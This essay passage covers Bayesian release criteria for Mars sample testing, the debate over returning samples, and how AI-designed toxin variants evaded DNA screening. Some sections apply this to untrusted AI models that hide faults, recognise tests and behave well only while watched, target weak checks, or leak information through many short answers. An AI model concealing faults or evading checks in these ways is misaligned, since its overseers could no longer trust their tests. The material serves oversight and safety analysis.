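Sensitivity is the weakest input. With the values in the worked example, 11 negative tests bring the probability below one in a million. If the true sensitivity to Martian life were 0.50 instead of 0.99, the same 11 results would leave a probability of about 0.006, or 1 in 160, and no one could detect the mistake from the results. COSPAR's group called for trials on rocks that resemble Martian ones, but those trials can only use life from Earth.

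The formula also assumes that each new portion has its own 75% chance of containing the life. If the life instead had a 75% chance of being in one particular tube, and inspectors took every portion from that tube, more tests would soon stop helping. One time in four, the tube would not contain the life and every test would be negative, so the probability of life would never fall below 0.20.

### Where "one in a million" came from

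COSPAR's group left the level of assurance open. Planners usually quote one in a million, a figure the European Science Foundation traced to a 1973 notice in the Federal Register, the US government's official journal. The notice treated a risk that small as "essentially zero", requiring no further action from regulators. The Food and Drug Administration adopted the figure, apparently without consulting many experts, and other regulators followed.

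As the one-in-a-million figure spread, its meaning changed. US food safety regulators use it for a person's chance of getting cancer over a lifetime, and Britain's Health and Safety Executive uses it for a person's chance of dying in a year. Hospitals and drug makers use it for the chance that a living microbe remains on a sterilised item, a choice that the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention called "strictly arbitrary."

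In 1999, a NASA letter set the protection requirements for a Mars sample return mission. The chance of releasing a single unsterilised particle 0.2 micrometres or more across had to be below one in a million. According to the European Science Foundation, NASA wanted a starting point that governments and the public already accepted and that was strict enough to expose problems with design and cost.

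In 2012, the Foundation's study group kept the probability but cut the particle size to 0.01 micrometres. It would tolerate particles up to 0.05 micrometres if engineers could do no better at reasonable cost. Biologists had found smaller microbes since the 1990s, and the group also wanted to cover viruses and gene transfer agents, which are virus-like particles that carry genes between microbes. The group had new measurements to justify changing the size but nothing comparable for the probability.

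The 1999 limit applied to leaks, not to life that inspectors fail to detect. Engineers can estimate the chance of a leak from a container's design and the conditions it will meet. The assurance that testing provides depends on the prior, the capture rate and the sensitivity to an unknown organism, all of which are largely matters of judgement. In the talk *Mars Sample Return MSR mission Bayesian statistics for planetary protection*, the statistician Noel Cressie nevertheless uses the same number, one in a million, as an example of the risk threshold that determines how many portions of each tube to test.

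Aviation regulators had better evidence for their limit because they could start from accident records, and no such records exist for escaped Martian organisms. Aircraft had suffered about one serious accident per million flight hours, and failures of the aircraft's own systems caused about a tenth of them. Regulators decided that new aircraft should do no worse, which gave a limit of one accident per ten million hours from all system failures together. They then assumed, arbitrarily, that an aircraft has about a hundred systems whose failure could be catastrophic, and allowed each system one failure per billion hours.

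An arbitrary number can be useful if someone sets it before the samples arrive. Without one, two honest inspectors could disagree about whether the same results rule out life.

One in a million is the factor by which containment reduces a risk of unknown size, and the European Science Foundation also warned against reading it as the risk to Earth. A sample that would be harmless if it escaped poses no risk, with or without containment.

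### Comparing the rock with lifeless chemistry

The 2002 rule had a practical flaw because it allowed untreated rock out only if tests found no organic carbon, and most Mars samples probably contain some. *Mars sample return campaign*, the 2026 account of a joint NASA and European Space Agency protocol, puts the expected concentrations at tens of parts per million or less. Organic molecules are common throughout the solar system and form readily without life. Better instruments would have detected carbon in more samples and so moved them into the uncertain category, where untreated portions could stay for decades.

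The team behind the protocol worked from 2023 to 2024 and set a different test. *The abiotic background as a central component of a Sample Safety Assessment* (Teece, Beaty and colleagues, 2025) describes the central idea, which is to compare the samples with the *abiotic baseline*, the mixture of organic molecules that chemistry without life would produce. Inspectors would ask whether such chemistry could account for everything they found. If so, they might release the samples without sterilising them; otherwise, the samples would go to "hold and review."

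The comparison works because living things use some molecules much more than others. Life on Earth builds its proteins from about 20 amino acids, nearly all in one of two mirror-image forms, and links them into long chains. Chemistry without life tends to make a wider variety of molecules, with the two mirror-image forms in similar amounts. An organism unlike any on Earth might use different building blocks, but it would probably still use a few heavily, and inspectors could notice that pattern without knowing which ones to look for.

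The protocol has three steps. Inspectors first measure how much the rock varies within and between tubes to calculate how many portions to test. The capture rate depends on how uniform the rock is, as it did for Apollo. They then compare the organic molecules with the abiotic baseline. The third step, taken only if they find evidence of life, is to investigate whether it is ancient or recent and whether it came from Mars or Earth.

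According to *Mars sample return campaign*, inspectors could treat a sample with only ancient remains as non-hazardous, because fossils don't reproduce. The 2002 rule was stricter, since evidence of past life was enough to keep untreated portions in quarantine. The looser rule depends on telling old molecules from new ones. Over time, long chains break into pieces, fats lose their reactive parts and proteins break down. A sample with no chains of three or more units, for instance, would look ancient. The team admits that some of these changes, which are known from Earth, may not occur in the same way on Mars.

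Inspectors would identify contamination from Earth using records of the microbes in the rooms where engineers built the spacecraft, along with test surfaces placed near the equipment to collect stray material. They could also sequence any DNA or protein fragments and compare the results with databases of life on Earth. They might treat a sequence with no match as hazardous until they had shown it was safe.

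The team puts great weight on not mistaking an Earth microbe for a Martian one, which would be a scientific embarrassment. The opposite mistake is more dangerous, because an inspector who dismissed a Martian organism as contamination might release it. That mistake would be easiest to make if life on the two planets were related or had come to use similar molecules, and the team itself raises this possibility.

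In 2002 the National Research Council wanted laboratories to concentrate on techniques such as the polymerase chain reaction, which copies tiny amounts of DNA until there is enough to study. The newer protocol drops this method because it copies contamination just as readily and works only on molecules built like those of Earth. Reading molecules directly avoids both problems but requires more material. One existing method can identify species from about 2 picograms (trillionths of a gram) of DNA. A typical bacterium contains roughly 5 thousandths of a picogram, so the method needs DNA from about 400 cells and could easily miss life in a portion with only a dozen living cells.

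A hold may also be hard to end. Detecting a biological pattern that did not come from Earth would be enough for a hold, although the team's definition of a biological hazard requires that the agent could do substantial harm. The team found no definitive way to tell whether Martian biochemistry was alive and able to reproduce, so reviewers could not show that the source was dead. They might have to choose between sterilising the sample and keeping it in containment indefinitely.

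Smith and McDonnell (2025), in *Mars Sample Return*, report the team's initial conclusion that the assessment is feasible without using up too much of the samples. This conclusion is encouraging, but it comes from planning. Cressie notes that the samples are still on Mars and have produced no data, so the number of portions has to be worked out from existing knowledge and computer simulation. Teece and colleagues list detection limits and the chemistry of lifeless Mars among the subjects that need more research. Both affect the sensitivity, which is still the least certain input to the calculation.

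### The same calculation for an AI model

An AI developer can use COSPAR's formula to decide how many outputs to check before releasing a model. Suppose the model might have a hidden fault, such as writing a security hole into a program that otherwise works, and the prior probability that it does is 0.50. If the model has the fault, it appears in one output in 10,000, which is the capture rate. The developer's check finds 95% of the faults in the outputs it examines and never gives a false alarm.

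One clean output barely lowers the probability, from 0.50 to 0.49998. The developer needs about 145,000 clean outputs in a row to bring it down to one in a million. At five minutes each, checking them would take one person about 12,000 hours, or six years of full-time work.

The same method gives approximate figures for other faults and for a looser level of assurance.

| Share of outputs that show the fault | Clean outputs needed for 1 in 1,000 | Clean outputs needed for 1 in 1,000,000 |
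|---|---:|---:|
| 1 in 100 | 720 | 1,450 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 7,300 | 14,500 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 73,000 | 145,000 |
| 1 in 100,000 | 730,000 | 1,450,000 |

Making the required assurance a thousand times stricter only doubles the testing, while looking for a fault that is ten times rarer multiplies it by ten. The developer's most important choice is therefore how rare a fault to look for. If 145,000 outputs come back clean but the fault appears once in 100,000 outputs, the probability that the model has it falls only from 0.50 to 0.20. If a model with that fault produced a million outputs a day, the fault would appear about ten times a day.

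The result also depends heavily on the assumption of no false alarms. Even a check with a specificity of 0.99 would raise about 1,450 false alarms over 145,000 harmless outputs, so the developer would practically never see a clean run of that length. Someone would have to investigate each alarm and correctly dismiss it, and a reviewer who had already dismissed a thousand might not look hard at the next one.

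COSPAR's formula breaks down here because it assumes that every portion without the hazard tests negative, which ignores false alarms on those portions. This barely matters for Mars rock, where a full calculation gives 0.205 in the worked example instead of 0.206. But with a capture rate of 1 in 10,000 and a specificity of 0.99, the formula wrongly makes each clean output slightly raise the probability of a fault. A developer can allow for false alarms by replacing 1 − *cs* with *c*(1 − *s*) + (1 − *c*)*t*.

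Developers have some advantages over geologists. Checking a file does not use it up, and a model can produce as many test outputs as the budget allows. If the developer wants to release only one output, such as a program, inspectors can examine all of it, and the capture rate is 1. One negative result from a check with 95% sensitivity and no false alarms then lowers the probability of a hazard from 0.50 to about 0.05. Running the same check again may add nothing, because it is likely to miss the same fault twice, so a different kind of check would help more.

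### Why a model is not a rock

The figure of 145,000 holds only if the outputs are independent samples of what the model will do after release, and test outputs often aren't. Suppose the fault appears only in response to one kind of request, which makes up 1 in 10,000 user requests. The developer collects 1,450 typical requests and has the model answer each one 100 times. This produces 145,000 outputs, but there is only about a 13% chance that the requests include at least one of the dangerous kind. If every output is clean, the probability of the fault falls only from 0.50 to 0.46. A geologist who took 100 portions from the same pebble would have a similar problem.

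The developer could collect more varied requests, but users will still send some that nobody tried. The kinds of request may also change after release, or the developer may retrain the model. By contrast, a Mars rock in a sealed tube stays much the same while inspectors test it, so their results still apply to the rest of the tube.

If an untrusted model recognised the test and behaved well until the test ended, the capture rate during testing would be zero, whatever the rate in ordinary use. The model might also put its faults where the check is weakest, and the sensitivity the developer measured on accidental faults would then be an overestimate.

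Even a small chance of such behaviour limits how far clean outputs can lower the probability of the fault. Suppose the developer thinks that a model with the fault would have a 1% chance of recognising every test and hiding the fault. However many clean outputs the model produces, the probability of the fault won't fall below about 1 in 100, which is 10,000 times the target. Reaching one in a million would require evidence that the chance of concealment was no more than about one in a million. Clean outputs can't provide that evidence, because a model that was hiding the fault would produce them too.

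## The dispute over bringing Mars samples to Earth at all

COSPAR's framework describes how inspectors should test Mars samples in a laboratory on Earth, but some people object to that plan. Robert Zubrin, an aerospace engineer who campaigns for settling Mars, considers the precautions pointless. The International Committee Against Mars Sample Return opposes bringing samples to Earth until tests elsewhere have ruled out an infection. Space agencies have taken a position between these two. *Reply to Siqueira-Batista and Gómez* (Whetsel, Levine and colleagues, 2025) endorses "assured containment" of any unsterilised Martian material and describes it as central to American and European planning.

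### What meteorites prove

Impacts on Mars throw rocks into space, and some of them land on Earth. Zubrin argues that microbes could survive the trip, in which case Earth has been exposed to Martian life for billions of years and a quarantine would protect it from something already here. In a 2000 magazine article, quoted in Science 2.0's *Debunked the planetary protection racket*, he called the threat of back contamination "not only illusory but hallucinatory."

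The figures that best support his case come from a committee that rejected it. In the National Academies' *Assessment of Planetary Protection Requirements for Mars Sample Return Missions* (2009), the committee estimated that about 500 meteorites heavier than half a kilogram fall on Earth each year. Of 210 that people in populated regions saw fall between 1815 and 1960, three came from Mars. The committee rounded this to 1 in 100, or about five Martian meteorites a year, which together would weigh at least 2.5 kilograms. *Martian Samples on Earth, Planetary Protection from Contamination Becomes Hot Issue* (David, 2023) puts the weight of the Perseverance collection at roughly a pound (0.45 kilograms). So each year, without quarantine, Earth may receive five times as much Martian rock as the mission would bring back in total. At that rate, five million such meteorites have fallen in the last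 million years. If only one in a million had carried a living organism, five meteorites would have brought life from Mars to Earth in that time.

The committee also accepted that microbes might survive the trip from Mars to Earth inside a meteorite. Several Martian meteorites show little shock damage from the impact that launched them, and the fall through Earth's atmosphere heats only their outer few millimetres. The meteorites in collections spent between 350,000 and 16 million years in space. The committee thought that even *E. coli*, which tolerates radiation poorly, could last 6 million years inside a rock.

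It nevertheless concluded that meteorites don't remove the need for quarantine. Nobody knows whether a living organism has ever made the journey. Martian meteorites have done no visible harm in modern times, but nobody can rule out that they did in the distant past. A returned sample would also spend less than a year in space, inside a protective container, so an organism in it would have a much better chance of arriving alive.

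I would put most weight on that last point, because the meteorite argument covers only organisms that can survive the natural route.

An organism that couldn't survive being blasted off Mars, or thousands of years of cold and radiation in space, may never have reached Earth alive, but it might easily survive a few months in a sealed tube. In the models the committee cited, about 1% of the rock thrown off Mars reaches Earth within 16,000 years and 0.01% within a century. Even a century is more than a hundred times as long as the mission's return trip.

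An organism too delicate to survive on a meteorite could still be dangerous on Earth, though Zubrin's supporters might argue otherwise. Earth is far gentler than space. Rats and crabgrass would die on a meteorite, but both do well here.

Perseverance's samples also differ from Martian meteorites in the type of rock. Nearly all the meteorites found so far are volcanic, and hard rock is more likely to survive being blasted off a planet. The rover has also collected mudstone, which formed in water, and the mission's scientists chose samples partly for their chance of preserving traces of life.

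Natural deliveries of material to Earth can still be good evidence about the risk of a planned delivery when the two are similar. In the National Research Council's *Evaluating the Biological Potential in Samples Returned from Planetary Satellites* (1998), a task group presumed that meteorites and cosmic dust had already exposed Earth to much the same risks as samples from the small bodies they came from. Partly for that reason, it was willing to accept samples from some of those bodies without special containment. Martian meteorites lower the probability that a hardy organism from Mars would do harm, though nobody can calculate by how much, and they provide almost no evidence about a fragile one.

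### Could a Martian microbe do any harm?

Zubrin's second argument is that Martian microbes have never adapted to infecting humans. Walker (2013) describes and disputes this argument in *Could Microbes Transferred On Spacecraft Harm Mars Or Earth*. McLane goes further in *Will Mars challenge the "prime directive"?*, where he expects any life on Mars to be too specialised to interact with life from Earth. He would isolate the samples only as far as the science requires.

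The 1998 task group agreed with much of this. It thought organisms without hosts were very unlikely to evolve the ability to cause disease, and those on small bodies would probably do badly in Earth's oxygen. But some microbes from soil and water infect mammals they did not evolve alongside, so the group would not call the risk zero.

Dirk Schulze-Makuch, an astrobiologist in Berlin, told David that there was probably little danger, partly because of the meteorites, but that we have only one biosphere. It can be worth spending a lot of money to avoid a small chance of an enormous and permanent loss. This is a better reason for a quarantine than saying the risk is "not zero", which is true of every risk and would justify any expense.

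The National Academies' *Goals of and Rationales for Planetary Protection Policies* acknowledges that keeping samples confined would limit access to them, add time and cost, and require instruments that nobody had planned. If Zubrin is right, scientists would accept these burdens for no benefit.

### Testing the samples somewhere else

Barry DiGregorio, director of the International Committee Against Mars Sample Return, told David that scientists should study samples only on Mars or in a space station near the Moon until a space agency has ruled out infection. His case begins with the two Viking landers, which reached Mars in 1976. In one experiment, a lander added a solution containing radioactive carbon to Martian soil, and the soil gave off radioactive gas, as living microbes would. But another instrument found no organic matter, and NASA did not accept the gas as evidence of life.

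Gilbert Levin and Patricia Straat, who ran that experiment, never accepted NASA's interpretation. The Buckingham Centre for Astrobiology's *Veteran Astrobiologists Criticize Article Calling for Relief of Anti-Contamination Requirements* (2017) summarises their argument that there must be some small chance that Mars has life, because later landers did find organic matter and NASA itself calls the Viking results ambiguous. Levin and Straat wanted NASA to repeat and extend the experiment, and complained that it had rejected every such proposal for 41 years.

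The request is reasonable, although most researchers attribute the gas Viking detected to reactive chemicals in the soil. A new result could change the estimated probability of life on Mars before anyone brought a sample to Earth. A negative result could not show that the samples are safe, because it would cover only the soil tested, and life might be in a rock somewhere else. Viking also illustrates the scientific objection to relying on a distant robot. Researchers have argued about the gas for fifty years, and nobody has been able to test the same soil in a better laboratory.

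A newer proposal would put the laboratory on the Moon. Frederick Moxley, who directs a security consultancy in Idaho, and Anthony Ricciardi, who studies invasive species at McGill University, published it online in the journal *Ambio* on 28 May 2026, according to cislunarspace.cn's *Mars samples should be quarantined on the moon first* (2026). They want all extraterrestrial samples sent there first and handled only by robots. David (2026) reports in *Scientists call for a secure lunar quarantine facility for extraterrestrial samples* that they argue no laboratory on Earth can be guaranteed to contain an unknown organism after an accident. The Moon has no known life for a leaked organism to infect.

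The proposal would also remove the risk that the capsule might break open on landing, which no laboratory on Earth can deal with. NASA and the European Space Agency had planned to drop the capsule in the Utah desert. Under the lunar plan, samples would be tested before they came near Earth.

Ricciardi answers Zubrin's point about adaptation with a scenario he calls "rebound contamination", in which a microbe from Earth travels to Mars on a spacecraft, changes there, and returns. It would already be suited to life on Earth. He and Moxley point to *Enterobacter bugandensis*, a bacterium whose strains on the International Space Station have become genetically distinct from those on the ground. But the station is warm and has air, water and people, whereas a microbe on the surface of Mars would probably be dormant and so would barely evolve.

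*Protecting Earth From Extraterrestrial Contamination* (Cowing, 2026) describes a 1981 study that designed an orbiting quarantine station with five modules. The Space Shuttle would have carried the station up, but NASA never built it.

The obvious objection to a lunar laboratory is cost. NASA gave up on an $11 billion plan to bring the samples straight to Earth. A capsule headed for Earth can use the atmosphere to slow down, but one headed for the Moon must carry fuel to brake. Somebody would also have to build the laboratory and stock it with bulky instruments. If a robot there broke down and an astronaut went in to repair it, the astronaut would need to be quarantined, as astronauts were during Apollo.

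Another difficulty is that, as the National Academies note, planners traditionally treat the Earth and the Moon as a single system when they discuss back contamination, so under existing policy a leak on the Moon would count as a failure. This makes sense if people will live at a lunar base and travel home from it.

Above all, the lunar laboratory would not settle when to release samples. It would protect Earth from leaks during testing, but its inspectors would need the same release criterion as inspectors on Earth. If their tests missed an organism, they would certify the sample as safe and send it to Earth.

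The National Research Council's 1997 recommendations, which the 1998 task group summarised, include a narrower ground for refusal that seems easier to defend. If controllers cannot verify on the way home that the container is still sealed, they should sterilise the sample or not return it. The mission can still go ahead, but the condition for refusing an unsterilised sample is set in advance.

### Records from before the launch

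Catharine Conley was NASA's planetary protection officer from 2006 to 2017. According to Dunya News' *Fears Mars astronauts won't come home alive*, she accuses officials at the Jet Propulsion Laboratory, which built Perseverance, of failing to clean the rover properly before launch, and says NASA dismissed her for raising concerns. She worries that microbes from Earth in the samples would make a rare Martian organism very hard to recognise.

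This is one person's allegation in a brief news report. Conley also left the post about three years before the rover's launch in July 2020, so she was not the officer in charge during the final cleaning. *Planning considerations related to contamination control* (Astrobiology, 2025), written by an expert panel, describes the rover's contamination controls as strict. But the underlying worry is common among specialists. John Rummel, who held the same NASA post before Conley, told David in 2023 that his chief concern was a microbe from Earth making the round trip and being mistaken for Martian life, rather than a dangerous Martian organism.

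Contamination can lead inspectors to hold back harmless rock or release something hazardous. The National Academies committee added that a false positive might make future missions look too risky to attempt.

A record of the substances on a rover at launch helps inspectors distinguish contamination from Martian material. Suppose the rover left Earth with traces of 100 organic substances, from lubricants to skin oils, and engineers recorded 90 of them. If inspectors later find a substance in a sample that matches none of the 90, it may be one of the ten the engineers missed, or it may come from Mars. Nobody can go back and swab the rover as it was before launch. If the inspectors hold every sample with an unmatched substance, traces of a technician's hand cream could keep harmless samples in quarantine for decades. But if they get used to blaming the incomplete list, they may release a sample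 whose unmatched substance did come from Mars.

A better laboratory instrument may not help, because it will also detect more unrecorded contamination. The 2025 panel was working on requirements for the period after the samples reach Earth, when laboratory staff will add their own contaminants.

AI developers face the same problem when they let an untrusted model edit a large program. A reviewer who later finds a strange function needs to know whether the model wrote it or it was already there. A hash taken before the run would show that a file had changed, but the reviewer needs a full copy of the original to see how. These records are easy to make before the run and may be impossible to reconstruct afterwards.

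### Two missions and a race

The United States has no mission in place to bring its Mars samples to Earth. Congress ended support for the existing return programme in January 2026 (Brown, 2026, *The programme to return Perseverance's rock samples from Mars was cancelled*). The last estimate was that the programme would cost about $11 billion and deliver the samples in 2040 (David, 2026, *NASA's New Mars Sample Return Effort Detailed*).

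In November 2026 NASA announced a new attempt to bring the samples back. Starting in January 2027, a team will spend about a year comparing ways to do this, and its final report is due in the winter of 2027–28. *NASA Looking for New Ways to Return Perseverance Samples From Mars* (Smith, 2026) reports that the team will consider whether NASA can remove "certain constraints". *NASA Establishes Mars Forward Operational Risk and Contamination Evaluation (M-FORCE) Tiger Team* (Cowing, 2026) reports that NASA set up a separate team in August to shape its planetary protection protocols. The 1997 recommendations called for an independent body to approve any loosening of the rules after the first mission. It would be sensible to require the same approval for any loosening before that mission.

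China is further ahead, and plans to launch Tianwen-3 around 2028 and return samples around 2031. The mission has reached the engineering prototype stage, and its chief scientist, Hou Zengqian, expects to settle on a landing site by the end of 2026, according to Xinhua's *Chief scientist of China's Tianwen-3 mission says search for signs of life* (2026). China has yet to build the planetary protection laboratory in Hefei where staff will sterilise, unseal and process the samples and assess their biological risk. Xinhua's *China to build planetary protection lab for Mars sample-return mission* (2026) quotes no release criterion, but reports an official's assurance that China will follow COSPAR's policies.

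Some Americans doubt such assurances. Mike Gold, a space company executive and former NASA official, said in 2023 that he feared China and Russia were paying lip service to planetary protection. He conceded that Chinese officials said in private that they followed the rules, but he wanted them to explain how at the United Nations or a similar forum. Reports from Xinhua, a state news agency, are not that kind of explanation. Gold's remarks are also weak evidence, since they rest on informal conversations and predate the plans for Hefei.

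Rivalry puts pressure on the schedule. Global Times' *NASA renews Mars sample-return push as US media cites China pressure* (2026) quotes the Chinese space expert Pang Zhihao, who warned that rushing to be first "could compress essential testing and verification procedures". Pang was criticising American talk of a race, in a state-run newspaper, but his warning applies equally to Tianwen-3, China's own sample-return mission. Good launch opportunities for Mars come about every 26 months, and once the spacecraft is on its way home, the receiving laboratory has a fixed deadline. Apollo's laboratory also had a fixed deadline, and it opened with known faults. If the laboratory for Mars samples is late, the rocks can stay in a sealed container until it is ready, which astronauts could not have done.

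Degroot, the historian of the Apollo quarantine, told David that space agencies would have a strong incentive to put easy access to the samples ahead of strict containment. After the samples arrive, the country that got them first will want results first, and each month in quarantine will give its rival time to catch up.

A rival's mission also limits how much one country can achieve by being careful. Suppose both countries bring back living organisms, and the chance of an escape is 1 in 1,000 for the first country and 1 in a million for the second. The chance of at least one escape is then about 1.001 in 1,000. If the second country cuts its own risk a thousandfold, the total barely changes. The second country would do far more for its own safety by helping the first to improve its quarantine.

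The same reasoning weakens the case for one country abstaining alone. If China's Tianwen-3 mission returns samples, leaving Perseverance's tubes on Mars will protect Earth only from any organisms that live in Jezero Crater but not at the Chinese site. A lunar laboratory would work only if every country with samples used it, and Moxley expects whoever reaches the Moon first to decide where a base goes and how it operates.

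### The same choices for an AI experiment

A developer with an untrusted model can decline to run the experiment, run it where almost nothing can leave, or run it and inspect what comes out.

Declining to run a dangerous experiment is the only option that doesn't require a test for the hazard. It makes the most sense when the result can wait, as it can with rocks on Mars, and when nobody else is about to run the same experiment less carefully. It makes less sense when the experiment could find a flaw that attackers may already be exploiting.

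A developer can keep almost all of an experiment's output in containment when the question has a short answer. To find out whether a model can prove a theorem, for example, the developer could have a program check the proof inside containment and release only "yes" or "no". One such answer is too short to contain a working attack or the design of a molecule. A thousand of them could encode about 125 characters of text, so the developer has to limit the number of questions as well as the length of the answers. This approach has much the same drawback as the lunar laboratory. Mathematicians usually want the proof itself, just as geologists want the rock, and someone will soon ask for its release.

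If the output is useful only outside quarantine, as a software patch is, the developer has to inspect it. The result of that inspection depends on the release criterion, the sensitivity of the tests and the records made before the run.

Developers can also make a version of Zubrin's argument by claiming that an output is harmless because something like it is already public. A reviewer can check this by asking whether the public version is as complete, as easy to use and as likely to reach the same people. Hints scattered across old papers may differ from tested instructions as much as a Martian meteorite differs from a sealed sample tube.

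## AI-designed toxins and the restriction of dangerous biology results

In late 2011 the US government asked a panel of outside experts whether two scientific papers were too dangerous to publish. Ron Fouchier's team in Rotterdam and Yoshihiro Kawaoka's in Wisconsin had altered H5N1 bird flu so that it spread through the air between ferrets, which catch flu much as people do. H5N1 seldom infects people, but it had killed more than half of those known to have caught it. The altered viruses were in high-security laboratories, but the panel worried that a reader could use the papers to make another one.

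### The bird-flu papers

The panel, the National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity, announced its advice in December 2011. It unanimously recommended that the journals, *Science* and *Nature*, publish the main conclusions but omit the details that would let someone repeat the experiments. A flu pandemic could kill millions of people, and the details could not be withdrawn once published. Supporters of the advice thought the vaccine makers and health officials who needed the details could receive them privately.

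Opponents replied that laboratories in countries where the virus was circulating needed to know which mutations to look for in poultry samples. Other virologists could not check a result without seeing the methods. Opponents also doubted that cutting the papers would keep the secret, since Fouchier had already described his work at a conference in Malta and a skilled virologist could work out much of the rest.

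The advice depended on a system for giving the full papers to approved people, and no such system existed. Flu researchers and health officials who met at the World Health Organization in February 2012 concluded that nobody could build one quickly, and favoured full publication after a delay. When the board met again in late March, it therefore had to choose, in practice, between publishing the papers and suppressing them. It backed publication of Kawaoka's revised paper unanimously and of Fouchier's by 12 votes to 6.

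The board did have new evidence. Fouchier's revision made clear that no ferrets had died after catching his virus through the air, and members had heard more about how the findings could help monitor wild viruses. But Michael Osterholm, who voted against Fouchier's paper, complained afterwards that officials had arranged the meeting to favour publication. The board had set no condition in December for changing its advice, so outsiders could not tell whether the papers had met a standard or the board had given in.

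The board could only advise, and the journals' editors decided what to print. The US National Institutes of Health had funded both projects and could put pressure on the authors, but since 1985 American policy had been to restrict federally funded basic research only by classifying it. The Dutch government had more legal control. It treated Fouchier's manuscript as an export and required him to get a licence before sending the revised version to *Science*. It granted the licence in April, and both papers were in print by the end of June.

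### What the DNA sellers missed

Twelve years after the bird-flu experiments, researchers at Microsoft obtained a dangerous result using AI. It concerned the companies that make DNA to order for laboratories. Many of these companies check who is buying and use software to compare each order with known dangerous sequences. *AI-Designed Proteins Expose Gaps in Biosecurity* (2025), an article from the American Institute of Chemical Engineers (AIChE), describes this screening as voluntary.

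In October 2023, Eric Horvitz, Microsoft's chief scientific officer, and his colleague Bruce Wittmann used AI to design thousands of digital versions of the plant toxin ricin. Ticong (2025) reports in *‘Up to 100%’ of AI-Crafted Toxins Escape DNA Screens, Microsoft-Led Team Finds* that DNA screening at two major companies missed up to 100% of the redesigned versions.

Horvitz and Wittmann then ran a larger test, the Paraphrase Project, with partners from the DNA industry. They produced 76,080 designs based on 72 proteins (62 toxins and 10 viral proteins) and sent them to four developers of screening software. According to Science News' *AI-designed proteins test biosecurity safeguards*, the software flagged nearly all the original proteins. Detection of the redesigned versions varied by tool, and Wittmann said in a Microsoft Research podcast that in some cases the software flagged "barely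 anything". The developers then corrected the software. *Toward AI-Resilient Screening of Nucleic Acid Synthesis Orders* reports a mean detection rate of 97% after the correction.

The 97% figure measures sensitivity only for the designs that computer predictions rated as more likely to work. Nobody made the proteins, so nobody knows how many were toxic. Arturo Casadevall, a microbiologist at Johns Hopkins University, told NPR that laboratory tests would be an important reality check, but that treaties against biological weapons might forbid them (WBHM, *AI designs for dangerous DNA can slip past biosecurity measures, study shows*). Researchers here might be able to make specimens of the hazard, which inspectors of Mars samples can't do, but they probably shouldn't.

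Laboratory work on harmless proteins is the nearest substitute for testing the toxins themselves. *The limits of sequence-based biosecurity screening tools* (Wittmann, Wheeler and colleagues, 2026) cites such work as evidence that current design software may not be good enough to defeat the corrected screening. The paper's own harder test of that screening was largely reassuring.

Real attempts to buy dangerous DNA seem to be very rare. James Diggans, who runs biosecurity at the DNA seller Twist Bioscience, told NPR that the company had referred orders to law enforcement fewer than five times in ten years. Suppose a seller received a million orders, five of them malicious, and its screening software wrongly flagged 0.1% of the harmless ones. The software would raise about 1,000 false alarms, so only about 1 alarm in 200 would be real. A seller therefore has to find out who the customer is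 and what the order is for before it can conclude much from an alarm.

### How the team released its findings

At a workshop in October 2023, a White House biosecurity official held up the first paper and told Horvitz, "You probably don't want to distribute this," according to The Tech's *Preventing the next bioweapon*. The team first told the people who could fix the problem, as Anthropic does with software flaws. Wittmann recalled that the major screening tools had a correction for the ricin designs within a week or two. The broader correction took ten months of confidential work, according to Microsoft's *Researchers find — and help fix — a hidden biosecurity threat*. In about July 2024, the team told the International Gene Synthesis Consortium, an industry group of more than 40 companies and organisations. By then, its members could install the corrected software.

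The authors also had to decide what to publish. They consulted government agencies and biosecurity groups, some of which urged full openness and others restraint. For each kind of information, the authors asked whether publishing it would make harm any easier, given that the design software was already free to download. Much of the information passed this test, and the final paper includes much that they had left out of a preliminary version in December 2024.

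The Tech reports that *Science* rejected the first submission because the description was too vague for anyone to reproduce the work. Horvitz gave a milder account on the podcast, saying that the reviewers asked for some of the sensitive details the authors had withheld. Either way, the authors could not get the paper through peer review simply by withholding details. They proposed that a third party permanently hold the sensitive material and give it to approved researchers, and *Science* agreed. In Microsoft's *When AI Meets Biology*, Horvitz writes that, to his knowledge, this is the first time a leading journal has formally endorsed such an arrangement.

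The third party is the International Biosecurity and Biosafety Initiative for Science (IBBIS), a nonprofit based in Geneva. Anyone can read the paper, which outlines the methods and gives the overall results. IBBIS holds the rest in three tiers. The first contains the redesigned sequences, the second adds a record of which ones the screening caught, and the third contains the computer code. Tessa Alexanian, the technical lead at IBBIS, said the authors thought each tier would help an attacker more than the one before.

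An applicant tells IBBIS who they are, where they work and what they want the material for. Applicants without an institution can explain why they don't have one. A committee of biosecurity experts then judges whether the applicant is a legitimate scientist doing relevant research. Alexanian described the rules as a list of grounds for refusal, because the authors wanted most applicants to succeed. IBBIS gives refused applicants its reasons and invites them to reply. Approved applicants sign an agreement that includes a promise not to disclose the material.

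IBBIS can lift the restrictions when the risk subsides, and if it can't continue, another trusted organisation will take over the material. Microsoft gave IBBIS an endowment to run the scheme permanently, modelled on one that supports a hundred-year study of AI at Stanford University. The scheme needs lasting funding because somebody will have to answer applications long after the authors have moved on. In 2012 the bird-flu board had no custodian for the full papers and no budget for one.

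Building the scheme was slow. Wittmann said the team wrote its first paper within a month, then spent between a year and a half and nearly two years deciding what to publish and how. By then the design software the team had tested was two years old. Diggans would like someone to repeat the study every six months, which will only be possible if the next team can reuse the scheme instead of negotiating a new one. The July 2026 follow-up reused the scheme, and its data are also available only through IBBIS.

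### Whom the restriction stops

Anyone with the right skills can repeat the design work using free software, a problem the team discussed early on. According to Microsoft's *The Paraphrase Project*, Jake Beal, who works on one of the screening tools, argued that there was no point in shutting out people who were "already in the room", but no reason to invite others in.

If Beal is right, the restriction matters only for people who could not have done the work themselves. In Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to study on strengthening biosecurity screening*, the synthetic biologist Natalio Krasnogor points out that they would also need expertise, equipment, time and money to turn a design into a useful amount of working toxin. So withholding the sequences stops only people who can do the difficult laboratory work but can't run the software. There may be few such people, and AI coding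 assistants will probably reduce their number.

Withholding the record of what the screening caught is easier to defend. Even a skilled attacker couldn't easily reproduce it, because testing designs against a seller's software requires having a copy or placing suspicious orders. Once every seller has updated, the part of the record that describes the old software will lose most of its value to an attacker, and IBBIS could release it. The part that describes what the corrected software still misses will stay dangerous for longer. Microsoft's announcement leaves open how anyone would decide that a risk had subsided. Setting a condition for release in advance would help, as it would have helped the bird-flu board.

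If hardly anyone is trying to misuse DNA orders, the restriction will prevent little harm in most years. It is still worth having if it places little burden on honest researchers.

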